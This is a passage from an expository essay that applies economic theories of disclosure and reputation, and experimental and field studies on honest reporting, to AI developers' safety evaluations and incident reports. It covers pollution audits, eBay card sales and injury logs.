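Unravelling requires claims that someone can check. Grossman notes that a doctor can prove where he trained, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify. "Our safest model yet" is also too vague. Where nobody can verify quality, a seller can offer a warranty against something people can observe, such as a breakdown, and buyers will suspect any seller that offers less than full cover. A developer could offer to pay for any damage its models do to other people's systems, although the victims would have to notice the damage and trace it to the models.

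### When there may be nothing to hide

Buyers in these models know that the seller has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Managers can withhold it if investors are unsure whether there is anything to disclose. According to Ostaszewski and Gietzmann's summary of the result in *Value creation with dyes disclosure option*, a manager who has information only some of the time does best to disclose it only when the value is above a cutoff.

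The cutoff is easy to find for the safety score. Let *r* be the probability that the developer has a result, and suppose that it wants outsiders to think as highly of its model as possible. It publishes any score above the estimate they would form if it stayed silent. Silent developers are a mixture of those with no result, whose models would average 0.5, and those hiding a score below the cutoff *t*, which average *t*/2. At the cutoff, publishing and silence are equally good, so

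*t* = [(1 − *r*) × ½ + *rt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *r*) + *rt*].

Solving this gives *t* = √(1 − *r*) / (1 + √(1 − *r*)).

| Chance that a developer has a result | Scores it withholds | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | below 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 9% | 90% |
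| 1 | none | 0% | none are silent |

More testing doesn't necessarily reduce hiding. When the chance that a developer has a result rises from 0.5 to 0.9, outsiders grow more suspicious of silence, and the cutoff below which developers hide their scores falls. But more developers have a result to hide, so about a fifth of all developers hide one in both cases. The hidden scores are always the worst ones, which outsiders most need to see.

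If the probability that a developer has run the test is 0.5, outsiders rate a silent developer's model at 0.41, which is the true average for silent developers. Ostaszewski and Gietzmann point out that no other disclosure cutoff would give silence a lower value. Developers that really have no result lose, because their models average 0.5 but outsiders rate them at 0.41, or at 0.24 if they think nine developers in ten have run the test. Such a developer would like to prove that it never ran the test, but this is hard to do.

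Outsiders can therefore properly suspect that a result is being withheld only if they know about the test or can guess that it was run. A developer that announces a test before running it can't withhold the result unnoticed, because everyone will know that a result exists. A list of planned evaluations published in advance may therefore be more useful to outsiders than several good scores published afterwards. This assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence, which is a question for experiments.

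*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) describes a case from the drug industry involving tests that outsiders did not know about. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the government that the company had concealed two internal studies. Prescriptions had already dropped sharply in 2007, after outside researchers published their own study.

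In Dye's model, a clean record of evaluations means only that each result was either good or missing. One could reply that everyone knows which tests a serious developer runs, so *r* is close to 1. This reply is fair for well-known benchmarks but much weaker for internal tests of unusual behaviour, which a developer may invent one week and drop the next.

### Records that a company can edit

A company can also remove evidence after someone has seen it. It might pay a customer to withdraw a complaint, or settle with a victim who agrees to stay silent. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) and *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) examine what happens when a long-lived player can edit the record that newcomers see.

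Suppose that in the reporting game, each quarter's outsiders learn whether the report they relied on was honest, but the developer can delete a finding of dishonesty before later outsiders see it, without any penalty. Later outsiders can't see that anything was deleted or how long the developer has been operating. The discount factor is 0.9.

The developer can now conceal an incident, collect 2, delete the finding and face the next outsiders with the same record as before, so the value of its future never falls. Each time it is honest when outsiders rely on it, it gives up 1, so its longer record must raise that value by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The value can never exceed 20, which is what the developer would earn by collecting 2 every quarter forever. It will therefore be honest in at most 18 of the quarters in which outsiders rely on it, even if it survives for hundreds of quarters.

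Pei's 2025 paper proves a general version of this argument for large populations who meet at random, with no honest types. Players who live long enough almost never cooperate if they can erase signals from their records. The same is true if they can add signals, provided the real signals are noisy enough for any signal to follow any action. Full cooperation is possible if signals are perfectly accurate and players can add but not erase them, because a genuine defection then stays on the record permanently. Very short-lived players don't cooperate because they have too little future to protect. Players with lifespans in between can sustain some cooperation, so a longer life does not always make a player more trustworthy.

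The 2023 paper adds the possibility that a firm is an honest type, which always supplies good products and never erases anything. The firm sells to a succession of customers and can erase the record of each period's conduct at a cost. An opportunistic firm then has a reason to behave well, because it cannot fake a long record of good conduct. Once its record is long enough, it can expect to earn more than it would by committing itself to good conduct.

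But getting there takes so long that the reputation is worth almost nothing at the start. In the example in Pei's paper, a trusted firm that always behaves well earns 1 per period. The opportunist's average payoff is at most

(1 − δ)*c*/δ,

where *c* is the cost of one deletion. With a δ of 0.9 and a *c* of 0.5, this is about 0.06. The result holds under the following conditions:

- Deleting a period's conduct costs less than behaving well in that period.
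- Customers see neither the deletions nor the firm's age.
- The firm's expected lifespan is very long compared with its patience.
- Customers see some chance, however small, that the firm is an opportunist.

If patience increases in step with lifespan, the collapse occurs only when honest firms are rare enough.

Customers expect an honest firm to have a long record, so they distrust a short one. Suppose half of all developers are honest, each has a 1% chance of closing in any quarter, and opportunists delete everything. An honest developer has an empty record only in its first quarter, so 1% of honest developers have one at any time, while every opportunist does. Only about 1% of developers with an empty record are therefore honest, and an honest newcomer starts with that reputation even though half of all developers are honest. Real opportunists would not delete everything, because a single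 honest report would then be convincing proof of honesty. Customers would still distrust short records, though, and more so the longer companies live.

An opportunist will build a longer record only if its prospects improve quickly as the record grows. Otherwise it will conceal, delete and stay where it is. But customers learn slowly when they know that firms can delete records, and if firms last long enough, customers require a longer record than any opportunist would be willing to build. Some opportunists therefore give themselves away in the first period, which means that staying hidden cannot be worth much more to them.

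Customers as a group suffer surprisingly little. They do about as well as they would if they could tell honest firms from opportunists and opportunists always behaved badly, although this measure gives no extra weight to early customers, who do poorly. Pei shows that limiting the visible record to a firm's most recent conduct never makes customers much better off, and helps the firm only if customers already think it quite likely to be honest.

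If AI developers could delete records of their failures this easily, they would all have clean records, and only the length of a record would matter. Pei cites research on eBay, where 99.3% of reviews were positive even though many buyers were dissatisfied.

Someone defending reputation could raise two good objections. First, outsiders know how long an AI developer has existed, so if it owes a report every quarter, they can see when one is missing. Missing incident reports are harder to detect, because incidents follow no schedule and outsiders don't know how many reports to expect. Second, deleting records may be expensive, because victims, regulators and web archives keep their own copies. Pei finds that when deletion costs more than good conduct, a patient firm earns nearly its commitment payoff and deletes nothing as long as it has any reputation to lose.

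### Not knowing how good the checks are

In the cases discussed so far, outsiders know how likely a check is to catch a dishonest developer. They rarely know this about a real developer. Five years without a scandal may mean that a company behaved well or that nobody was looking.

Deb and Ishii (2025) motivate *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* with "eco-friendly" labels, some of which are strict certificates and some fakes. The firm knows how much its label reveals, but customers don't. In their example, good conduct under one kind of monitoring produces exactly the same signals as bad conduct under the other.

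Applied to safety reporting, the problem might look like this. The figures are invented, and give the share of quarters that pass without bad publicity:

| | Alert press and auditors | Lax press and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest developer** | 95% | 99% |
| **Developer that conceals** | 80% | 95% |

An alert press catches more concealment but also makes more false accusations. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that the developer is honest and, separately, a 50% chance that the press is alert. Over many years, they see that 95% of the developer's quarters are quiet. This record fits two explanations equally well. Either the developer is honest and the press is alert, which had a probability of 10% at the start, or the developer conceals things and the press is lax, which had a probability of 40%. The developer's reputation is therefore still 20%, and more quarters at the same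 rate would not change it.

An opportunist watched by an alert press therefore gains nothing by turning honest, because outsiders would only conclude that it was hiding things from a lax press. Deb and Ishii's example has an equilibrium in which the firm always behaves badly, customers never trust it, and it earns 0 however patient it is. This happens even though customers think the firm might be committed to good conduct, provided they consider that sufficiently less likely than concealment from a lax press.

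The remedy is to show outsiders how good the checks are. If the firm has some action that reveals this, and customers think the firm might be a type that uses the action regularly, a patient firm can again secure nearly its commitment payoff or more. The types in Deb and Ishii's theorem alternate between a few periods of informing customers and ever longer periods of good conduct. They have to keep informing customers because noisy evidence never settles the question permanently, and doing so only at the start is generally not enough. A developer might, for instance, let an outside laboratory plant fake incidents in its logs, then publish how many its own staff found and reported.

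Another way to defend reputation is to deny that honesty under one set of checks would look exactly like concealment under another. Such a match is easy to construct with one kind of signal, but it would be a coincidence with several kinds, such as leaks, lawsuits and failed replications. Deb and Ishii note that ordinary reputation results hold again if good conduct produces a pattern of signals that bad conduct could never produce under any monitoring.

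### Expecting slightly too much of an honest developer

Outsiders may also be confident but slightly wrong about the checks. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows that even a tiny mistake can matter if it makes outsiders misjudge what a committed player's record would look like.

In the earlier replication example, an outside laboratory can reproduce 90% of an honest developer's results and 50% of an exaggerator's. Outsiders might correctly expect an opportunist to score 90% when it tells the truth and 50% when it exaggerates, but mistakenly expect a truly honest type to score 91%, perhaps because they imagine that a company with real integrity would also be unusually careful. A developer that always tells the truth scores 90%. Over a long enough record, this fits an opportunist that happens to be telling the truth better than it fits their idea of the honest type. Outsiders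 therefore become almost certain that the honest developer is an opportunist.

Vong calculates the damage for a firm that chooses between high and low quality. The firm would earn 2 per period if it could commit to high quality, and under the usual reputation argument, a patient firm can be sure of almost that much. With the mistaken belief, it can earn no more than if everyone knew it was an opportunist. That maximum is 1.75 if good signals follow high quality 90% of the time and low quality 50% of the time, but only 1 if they follow low quality 80% of the time.

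The mistake destroys the developer's reputation only if it goes in a particular direction. If outsiders expected an honest type to score 89%, the developer could match this by telling the truth 97.5% of the time, and its reputation would survive. In general, Vong finds that reputation works if the player can behave in some way that produces the record outsiders expect from the committed type. It fails if outsiders give some weight to views of the evidence under which the record fits an opportunist better than the committed type, whatever the player does. Holding honest developers to a standard that no developer can meet can therefore stop reputation from working.

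The smallest mistakes take a very long time to do harm. If the expected score is 91%, a one-point mistake, it takes about 7,800 results on average to cut the odds that the developer is honest by a factor of 100. It takes about 220 results if the expected score is 95%, and 32 if it is 99%, a nine-point mistake. The theorem concerns players with almost unlimited patience, for whom 7,800 results are a short wait. For a developer with a discount factor of 0.9, a one-point mistake hardly matters, but a nine-point mistake might.

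The argument also assumes that outsiders give zero probability to the correct figure of 90%. If they gave it even a small probability, the ordinary reputation result would hold again. This is the easiest assumption to reject, though people who are certain that a good company never has accidents are not hard to find.

Even where the theorem applies, a clean record still shows outsiders how the developer has behaved, though not what it would do if the temptation grew.

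### When hiding bad news is punishable

Laws that require companies to report incidents change what silence means, because they make it risky to stay silent about some incidents. In Grossman's model, outsiders expect companies to reveal good news, so silence is a bad sign. Marinovic and Varas show that silence can become a good sign when the law punishes companies for hiding bad news.

In one model, a sound company may develop a serious fault at any time, and only its manager knows whether it has. The manager wants outsiders to be confident that the company is sound. Proving this costs money, while admitting a fault has no direct cost. Hidden faults come to light at a rate μ, and each exposure brings an expected penalty θ, so hiding a fault costs the company μθ per year on average. Outsiders' full confidence is worth 1 per year.

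Suppose that one hidden fault in ten comes out each year and that the penalty is 5. The expected penalty for hiding a fault is then 0.5 per year. The manager gains by hiding it while outsiders are more than 50% confident in the company. Their confidence slowly falls, since a fault may have appeared since the last report. If faults are frequent enough for confidence to fall to 50%, a manager with a fault to hide starts to confess, but only with some probability.

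At that point, managers of faulty companies cannot all be expected to confess immediately. If outsiders expected them to, they would take silence today as proof of soundness and their confidence would jump to 100%, so a manager would prefer to stay silent. In equilibrium, managers confess just often enough for the mild reassurance from continued silence to offset the growing chance of a new fault. Confidence stays at 50% until a manager confesses or the truth comes out.

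A penalty of 10 would raise the loss from hiding bad news to 1 per year, as much as full confidence is worth. With any higher penalty, companies would disclose all their bad news immediately, so silence would prove that a company was sound. But like a fine for false statements, the penalty has no effect if the truth never comes out.

Liability also discourages companies from publishing good news. If silence already reassures outsiders, companies have less reason to pay for proof that nothing is wrong. Marinovic and Varas find that companies can even be better off with heavy liability than with none, because they save the cost of proving that they are sound. If AI developers published fewer favourable evaluations after a strict reporting law, that would not necessarily mean that safety had got worse.

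In the version of the model with temporary faults, managers wait longer to confess. They keep waiting below the 50% mark, hoping that recovery will make a confession unnecessary. A developer that expects to repair a flaw in its next AI model has the same reason to wait.

In practice the exposure rate depends on whether anyone investigates. Marinovic and Varas therefore add a whistle-blower who can investigate at a cost and earns a reward for proving concealment. There will then always be some companies that hide faults, however large the penalty, because if none did, nobody would investigate and hiding would be safe. The whistle-blower starts to investigate when the chance that a silent company is hiding a fault reaches the cost of investigating divided by the reward. If investigating costs a fifth of the reward, a silent company has nothing to fear from the whistle-blower while that chance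 is below 20%. A larger reward lowers this threshold but cannot bring it to zero.

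## Laboratory experiments on reputation and honest reporting

Reputation theory assumes that players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and plan backwards from the last round. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by having them play reputation games for real money.

In an experiment, the researcher knows the truth behind every message, sets the reward for a lie and decides what the recipient finds out. Experiments are therefore good evidence about how people respond to incentives and form beliefs, but much weaker evidence about how often a large company would conceal something. The subjects are mostly students, who play for an hour or two and typically earn less than €20. They have no colleagues who might leak their secrets, no shareholders and no reason to fear a lawsuit. The risk of leaks and lawsuits should make a company more careful than a student, but a company may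 also gain far more from a successful lie, and it can divide the work of concealment so that each employee does only a little.

### Borrowers and lenders

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a game much like the reporting game. In each of eight rounds, a lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who receives a loan either repays it or reneges. Most borrowers earn more by reneging, but there is a small chance that the experimenters have given a borrower payoffs that make repaying the better choice.

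In the sequential equilibrium, ordinary borrowers repay at first to pass for the rare borrowers who prefer repaying, then default more and more often as the game nears its end. Subjects behaved roughly this way after playing the eight-round game many times, but ordinary borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than the theory predicted.

Camerer and Weigelt's explanation is that lenders arrive with a "homemade" prior, a belief of their own that some people repay even when they could profit by reneging. Borrowers were behaving rationally if this belief added 17 percentage points to the probability the experimenters had set. In the reporting game with eight reports to go, an opportunist is certain to be honest only in the first quarter if the prior is 1%, but in the first five quarters if it is 17%.

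Camerer and Weigelt had proposed homemade priors, which are unobserved beliefs, to account for results that didn't quite fit the theory. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a version of the same game and got similar results with the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. Homemade priors of this kind could not explain the change.

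In the reporting game, the theory can make peculiar predictions about how payoffs affect behavior. Suppose a successful concealment brings the developer 3 instead of 2. In equilibrium, an opportunist conceals no more often than before, because its plan depends on outsiders' payoffs, which haven't changed. Outsiders, however, must rely on two thirds of the reports in the last rounds, up from half, to keep the developer indifferent between concealing and reporting honestly. It would be surprising if real people trusted a company more because it had more to gain by deceiving them. The theory may therefore describe the rough course of a relationship correctly but poorly predict the effect of a larger temptation or a heavier penalty.

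### Partners and strangers

People may cooperate to build a reputation or because they like cooperating. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) tried to separate these motives by varying whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely they thought they were to meet an irrational or altruistic opponent. Subjects who stayed with one partner cooperated more than those who met strangers, and they cooperated more in early rounds than in late ones, as Kreps and colleagues had predicted.

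But subjects who could not build reputations also cooperated, and they showed no sign of stopping after 200 single-shot rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of their subjects were altruistic types, so the reputations people built were well deserved. This partly answers the complaint that theorists invented the cooperative type to get the result they wanted.

The theory fits individual players less well. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, had 40 students play 20 single rounds of the prisoners' dilemma, each against a different person. Another 30 students played two games of ten rounds, with one partner per game. Each player got 800 points if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 1,000 and the other got nothing. The points determined a player's chance of winning a dollar.

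Players cooperated 22% of the time in the last ten single rounds, compared with 52% and 57% in the longer games. Cooperation in the longer games also lasted longer than predicted. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculated, where self-interested players randomise, cooperation starts at almost 70% and drops below 10% by the fifth round. In the experiment it stayed above 50% through the ninth round, and 14 of the 60 choices in the last round were cooperative. Only 3 of the 30 pairs played in a way that fitted the theory.

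Altruism alone could not explain the results either. Cooper and colleagues estimated that about one player in eight was an altruist, which fitted the single rounds but not the high level of cooperation in the longer games. A different assumption about the unusual type might fit better, but being able to change this assumption also makes the theory hard to reject.

These results suggest that backward induction is too pessimistic about how players behave in the last few rounds of a relationship, at least when each sees what the other has just done.

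The theory also predicts that a reputation builder will fare the same against one long-run opponent as against a series of short-run ones. But in the chain-store and buyer-seller games of *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*, long-run opponents challenged reputation builders significantly more than short-run opponents did. The builders were more predictable than in equilibrium, which made information about their past behaviour more valuable, and a long-run opponent could use it in later rounds. A regulator that expects to deal with a developer for years may likewise have more reason than a one-off customer to test its reports.

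### Honest until it matters

The lending and prisoners' dilemma games involve actions that the other player can see. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) studies messages instead, using a game based on Sobel's model of friends and enemies. The experiment had 417 subjects in 23 sessions in Paris.

In each of twenty rounds, the sender learns whether a hidden number is 0 or 1 and sends the receiver a message about it, which may be false. The receiver picks any number from 0 to 1, earns more the closer the pick is to the hidden number, and then learns the hidden number. The fifth round counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a computer that always reports the number truthfully. The others are people who earn more the further the receiver's pick is from the hidden number.

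In equilibrium, about 14% of the human senders would tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. In the standard sessions, 28% did so, and they earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner.

The tactic worked because receivers trusted a clean record too much. After four true messages, the sender was more likely to be a human about to lie than a computer. Yet receivers behaved as if the chance of a lie in the fifth round was about 29%, about the same as in the fourth. Of the receivers who had seen no lie, 57% trusted the sender at least as much in the fifth round as earlier, and only 24% became more cautious. The cautious group had higher expected earnings, 695 points against 615.

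Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to a mistake in the receivers' reasoning. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, and many seem to have assumed that these senders were equally likely to lie in every round. Of 100 senders, 20 are computers and 80 are human. If the humans lied at random half the time, only 5 of them would still have a clean record after four rounds, along with all 20 computers. A receiver who reasons this way thinks a sender with a clean record has a 20% chance of being human and a 10% chance of lying in the next message. This applies Bayes' rule correctly but overlooks that people save their lies for when they matter. A model in which three quarters of the subjects make this mistake fits the results well.

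Theory predicts that the share of senders using the tactic falls to about 7.5% if only one sender in ten is a computer, and rises to 18% if the fifth round counts ten times as much as the others. In the experiment, the share stayed roughly the same. Telling receivers what the senders were paid for also made little difference the first two times they played, although the receivers learned something after that. Outsiders may not get the same chance to learn, because they may see a developer go through the quarter when it is most tempted to misreport only once.

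The experiment provides little evidence about how many companies would behave like this. The experimenters paid senders to mislead people, and in the standard sessions each sender had to send about ten false messages over the twenty rounds. The receivers' mistake is more informative because nothing forced them to make it.

Receivers in this game could tell afterwards whether a message was true. When an honest forecast can turn out wrong, people find it harder to judge who is honest. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, an experiment on forecasters who care about their reputation, many forecasters told the truth even when another message would have served them better. Evaluators had difficulty learning the forecasters' strategies and treated accuracy as truthfulness. This error improved communication because it reduced the incentive to misreport. But the same error could be unfair to an AI developer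 whose honest evaluation result fails to replicate.

### Lies that nobody can prove

Readers of safety reports often learn only part of the truth, and the experiment closest to their situation is in *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021). A project manager looks at three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and tells an investor how many stars there are. The investor decides whether to invest. Then a random draw reveals one of the three cards to both players. The investment succeeds if that card has a star, and the investor never sees the other two. The manager earns 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 otherwise, whatever the card shows.

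A blank card therefore exposes a manager who claimed three stars. But no card can disprove a claim of two stars, because that claim implies two starred cards and one blank, so either kind of card is consistent with it.

In one treatment, 42 managers met a randomly chosen investor each round. In the other, 39 managers kept the same investor throughout. Everyone played 27 rounds, without knowing in advance how many there would be. The table shows how often managers told each kind of lie when they had the opportunity, leaving out the few managers who never lied:

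| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | Random investor each round | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Claims three stars, has one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Claims three stars, has two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Claims one or two stars, has fewer | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

A lasting relationship almost eliminated the lies most likely to be discovered. It had no statistically significant effect on lies that no card could disprove, which became more common as the game went on. Managers with a lasting partner told such lies at 36% of opportunities in the first nine rounds and 55% in the last nine.

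Reputation made the reports more accurate overall, reducing the share of untrue announcements from 50.4% to 30.5%. But 47% of the managers who lied in lasting relationships lied only in ways that nobody could prove, compared with 9% of liars who met random investors. In lasting relationships, these managers earned about 203 tokens per round, compared with 172 for other liars.

Investors punished proven lies much more than bad results. They invested with the same manager in the next round 16% of the time after the card exposed a lie, compared with 63% after a blank card that proved nothing.

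The investors had enough information to be more suspicious. They knew how likely each number of stars was, and their screens listed every past announcement, so they could have checked the announcements against the odds, as outsiders do in Luo and Wolitzky's model. Honest managers would announce two or three stars half the time, but managers with a lasting partner did so 72% of the time. Over 27 rounds, that is about 19 such announcements instead of 13 or 14, and the chance of an honest manager making at least 19 is below 3%. Yet Tergiman and Villeval found little sign that investors reacted when a manager's announcements departed from the expected pattern, though they did invest less often after two-star announcements as the game went on. If people rarely make this comparison when they know the odds and have the full list, readers of safety reports may not make it either.

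However, the design gave investors little reason to watch for lies. Investing paid 165 tokens on average and keeping the money paid 100, so an investor who was not very averse to risk would have done best to invest every time and ignore the announcements. In the standard equilibrium, managers would then be no more honest with a lasting partner than with strangers. They were more honest with lasting partners because investors were willing to lose money to punish liars, and managers seem to have expected this. Investors also did better with these unreliable announcements than in another treatment where managers could not send messages.

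Even in this experiment, investors learned something after every round. No experiment appears to pair the same two people for many rounds without ever giving the receiver evidence about the truth. The prediction that reputation has no effect when the exposure rate is 0 therefore rests on theory and on the last row of the table.

In some single-round experiments, senders lied less when both players knew that the receiver would later learn the truth than when the receiver never would. Reputation can't explain this difference, because the players meet only once, but shame might. The timing of disclosure may also matter. Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2012), in *Reducing deception through subsequent transparency*, noted earlier findings that senders deceive *more* when receivers are told beforehand about the senders' conflict of interest, and tested whether revealing it later helps.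 In similar experiments, senders have sometimes lied less when receivers had an even chance of learning both players' payoffs than when receivers were certain to learn them.

### Sharing the gains from honesty

In single-round experiments, senders whose interests conflict with the receiver's tend to reveal more than they would in equilibrium, although they also exaggerate. Most of these experiments restrict what senders can say, which might itself encourage exaggeration. Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, let senders write in natural language and found that they still revealed more than predicted and still exaggerated. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, observed that some senders deceived receivers even when their interests did not conflict.

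Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, found that people were less honest in repeated games, even though honesty can be an equilibrium in a lasting relationship. The subjects' behaviour looked more like what economists call babbling, in which messages carry no information.

The subjects had failed to agree on how to share the gains from honesty. If a receiver uses every true message entirely for its own benefit, the sender has little reason to keep telling the truth. Subjects communicated honestly when they could coordinate on giving the sender part of the gain in return for its information, which Wilson and Vespa call an "information rent". This resembles the compromise in Kivinen and Kuzmics's theory, where the receiver sometimes does what the sender wants after hearing bad news.

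For AI developers, the rent might be some leniency for incidents they report themselves. The experiment suggests that both sides need to know about this leniency in advance, because subjects did not reliably reach such a bargain through repeated play alone.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

The theory predicts that outsiders who know a developer has evidence will assume the worst if the developer stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

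In the earlier example, safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If outsiders know that every developer has a score but assume that silent ones average 0.3, every developer with a score below 0.3 will stay silent. These developers average 0.15, so outsiders overrate them and, without feedback, have no reason to revise their estimate. If outsiders learned the true average after each round, they would lower their estimate to 0.15, then to 0.075 and so on, and unravelling would resume.

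## Self-reporting in other industries

Companies in many industries report on their own conduct, and in a few cases researchers have checked those reports independently. They have retested factory emissions, bought goods that sellers had praised, and matched employers' injury records against insurance claims. These checks avoid the base-rate problem because they show what there was to report.

Outsiders find out whether a report was accurate much more often in some of these industries than in others. Hardly anyone used to recheck pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, whereas every company that forecasts its earnings later publishes the actual figure.

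### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and take measurements. The regulator can ban auditors who file false reports, and an audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. In practice, the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them.

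*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the regulator's help. About half the plants kept the old audit system. To find out how honest the auditors were, the researchers sent independent technicians unannounced to a sample of these plants to measure the same pollutants in the same places.

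Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the technicians found that 59% did. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention.

The auditors had a reputation to protect, but it was with the plants that hired them. A plant could look for an auditor known to be lenient, so leniency brought in business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably took no measurements.

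The researchers made four changes for the other half of the plants:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Technicians rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the experiment had changed how auditors behaved rather than merely attracting more honest ones.

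Rechecking one reading in five can be a serious threat to an auditor who lies often. If the technicians picked visits independently, an auditor who invented the figures on ten visits would have had about one chance in nine of avoiding every recheck. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much the rechecks achieved alone. They found tentative evidence that rechecks helped, since audit firms working at plants under the old system reported more accurately if technicians had recently rechecked one of their other clients. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that money mattered too.

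### Employers' injury logs

American employers keep logs of workplace injuries, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers to estimate the national total. Many injuries leave a second record because the worker claims compensation for lost wages. *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) linked individual cases in the two sets of records for six states from 1998 to 2002.

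Comparing two incomplete lists gives an estimate of how many cases are on neither. Suppose employers list 60 injuries, the compensation system lists 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The employers' list then includes 40 of the 50 compensation cases, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all injuries, there were 75 in total. The two lists together contain 70 different injuries, so five are on neither.

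This calculation assumes that an injury on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. An employer that pressures workers not to report injuries may keep the same ones off both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that had kept workers off the job, and that the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 were in neither set of records, so roughly 270,000 of the injuries missing from the survey, or about 80%, were in the compensation records. Even when evidence of an omission exists, someone has to compare the records to find it. Boden and Ozonoff also cite a 1998 Dutch study, which concluded that employers had reported only 35.6% of workplace injuries to the government.

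An employer that fails to record an injury may have misunderstood the rules rather than hidden the injury. Ruser describes follow-up research for the Bureau that includes interviews with employers about how they keep their logs.

Employers who record injuries honestly can still leave out much of the harm. *Is disability underreported following work injury?* (2002) followed injured workers after they returned to work and found that 16% were injured again within a year. It concluded that employers' logs may be accurate about a worker's first absence but understate the total time lost. An AI developer's incident report could also understate the harm if the developer files it within days and never updates it.

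### Claims about baseball cards

In 2001, sellers on the auction site eBay offered baseball cards whose value depended on tiny flaws that a scanned picture seldom showed. A seller could pay a professional to grade a card from 1 to 10 and seal it in plastic. Many sellers of ungraded cards described them as "gem mint", which means a 10.

Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, tracked 1,124 auctions of five well-known cards. Buyers paid about 33% more for an ungraded card if the seller claimed it was a 9, and 51% more if the seller claimed it was a 10, than for one the seller rated below 9. Jin and Kato then bought 107 ungraded cards, about half from the sellers making the boldest claims and half from sellers making moderate claims or none, and had professionals grade them.

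The genuine cards from the two groups had almost identical average grades, 7.30 for the bold sellers and 7.37 for the others. The card was counterfeit or never arrived in eleven purchases, nine of them from the bold group.

Buyers had good reason to doubt the boldest claims. Grading cost at most $20, and one Ken Griffey Jr. card sold for about $1,450 with a professional grade of 10, so anyone who really had a 10 would have paid for the grade. By the logic of Grossman's box of apples, buyers should have treated the missing grade as proof that the card was not a 10. They were sceptical and paid only $94 on average for an ungraded Griffey that the seller called a 10, but that was still more than they would have paid without the claim.

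eBay's ratings, which buyers and sellers give each other after a sale, predicted some kinds of honesty but not others. Sellers with good ratings were less likely to send a counterfeit or nothing at all, but the genuine cards they sent were in no better condition than other sellers' cards. Buyers notice when a card fails to arrive, but few can tell a 7 from a 9, and few of their comments mentioned quality. Tergiman and Villeval found much the same in the laboratory, where a lasting relationship discouraged the lies that a card could expose and had little effect on the rest.

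One eBay seller completed seven sales, then waited more than three weeks until the site no longer showed what the items had been. The seller then cheated buyers in 25 of the next 27 auctions, all within a week, and abandoned the account. Ettinger and Jehiel's senders used a similar tactic, telling the truth until the stakes rose, but the eBay seller could also start again under a new name.

A good record was still worth something to an honest seller. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established dealer sold matching lots of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name. A false claim about a baseball card could raise its price by several times that percentage, though the comparison is loose because the goods differ.

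### Earnings forecasts

Managers often forecast their company's earnings, and the accounts always show within months how close they were. As in Stocken's theory of company disclosure, this comparison is a noisy test of honesty, because an honest forecast can still be wrong.

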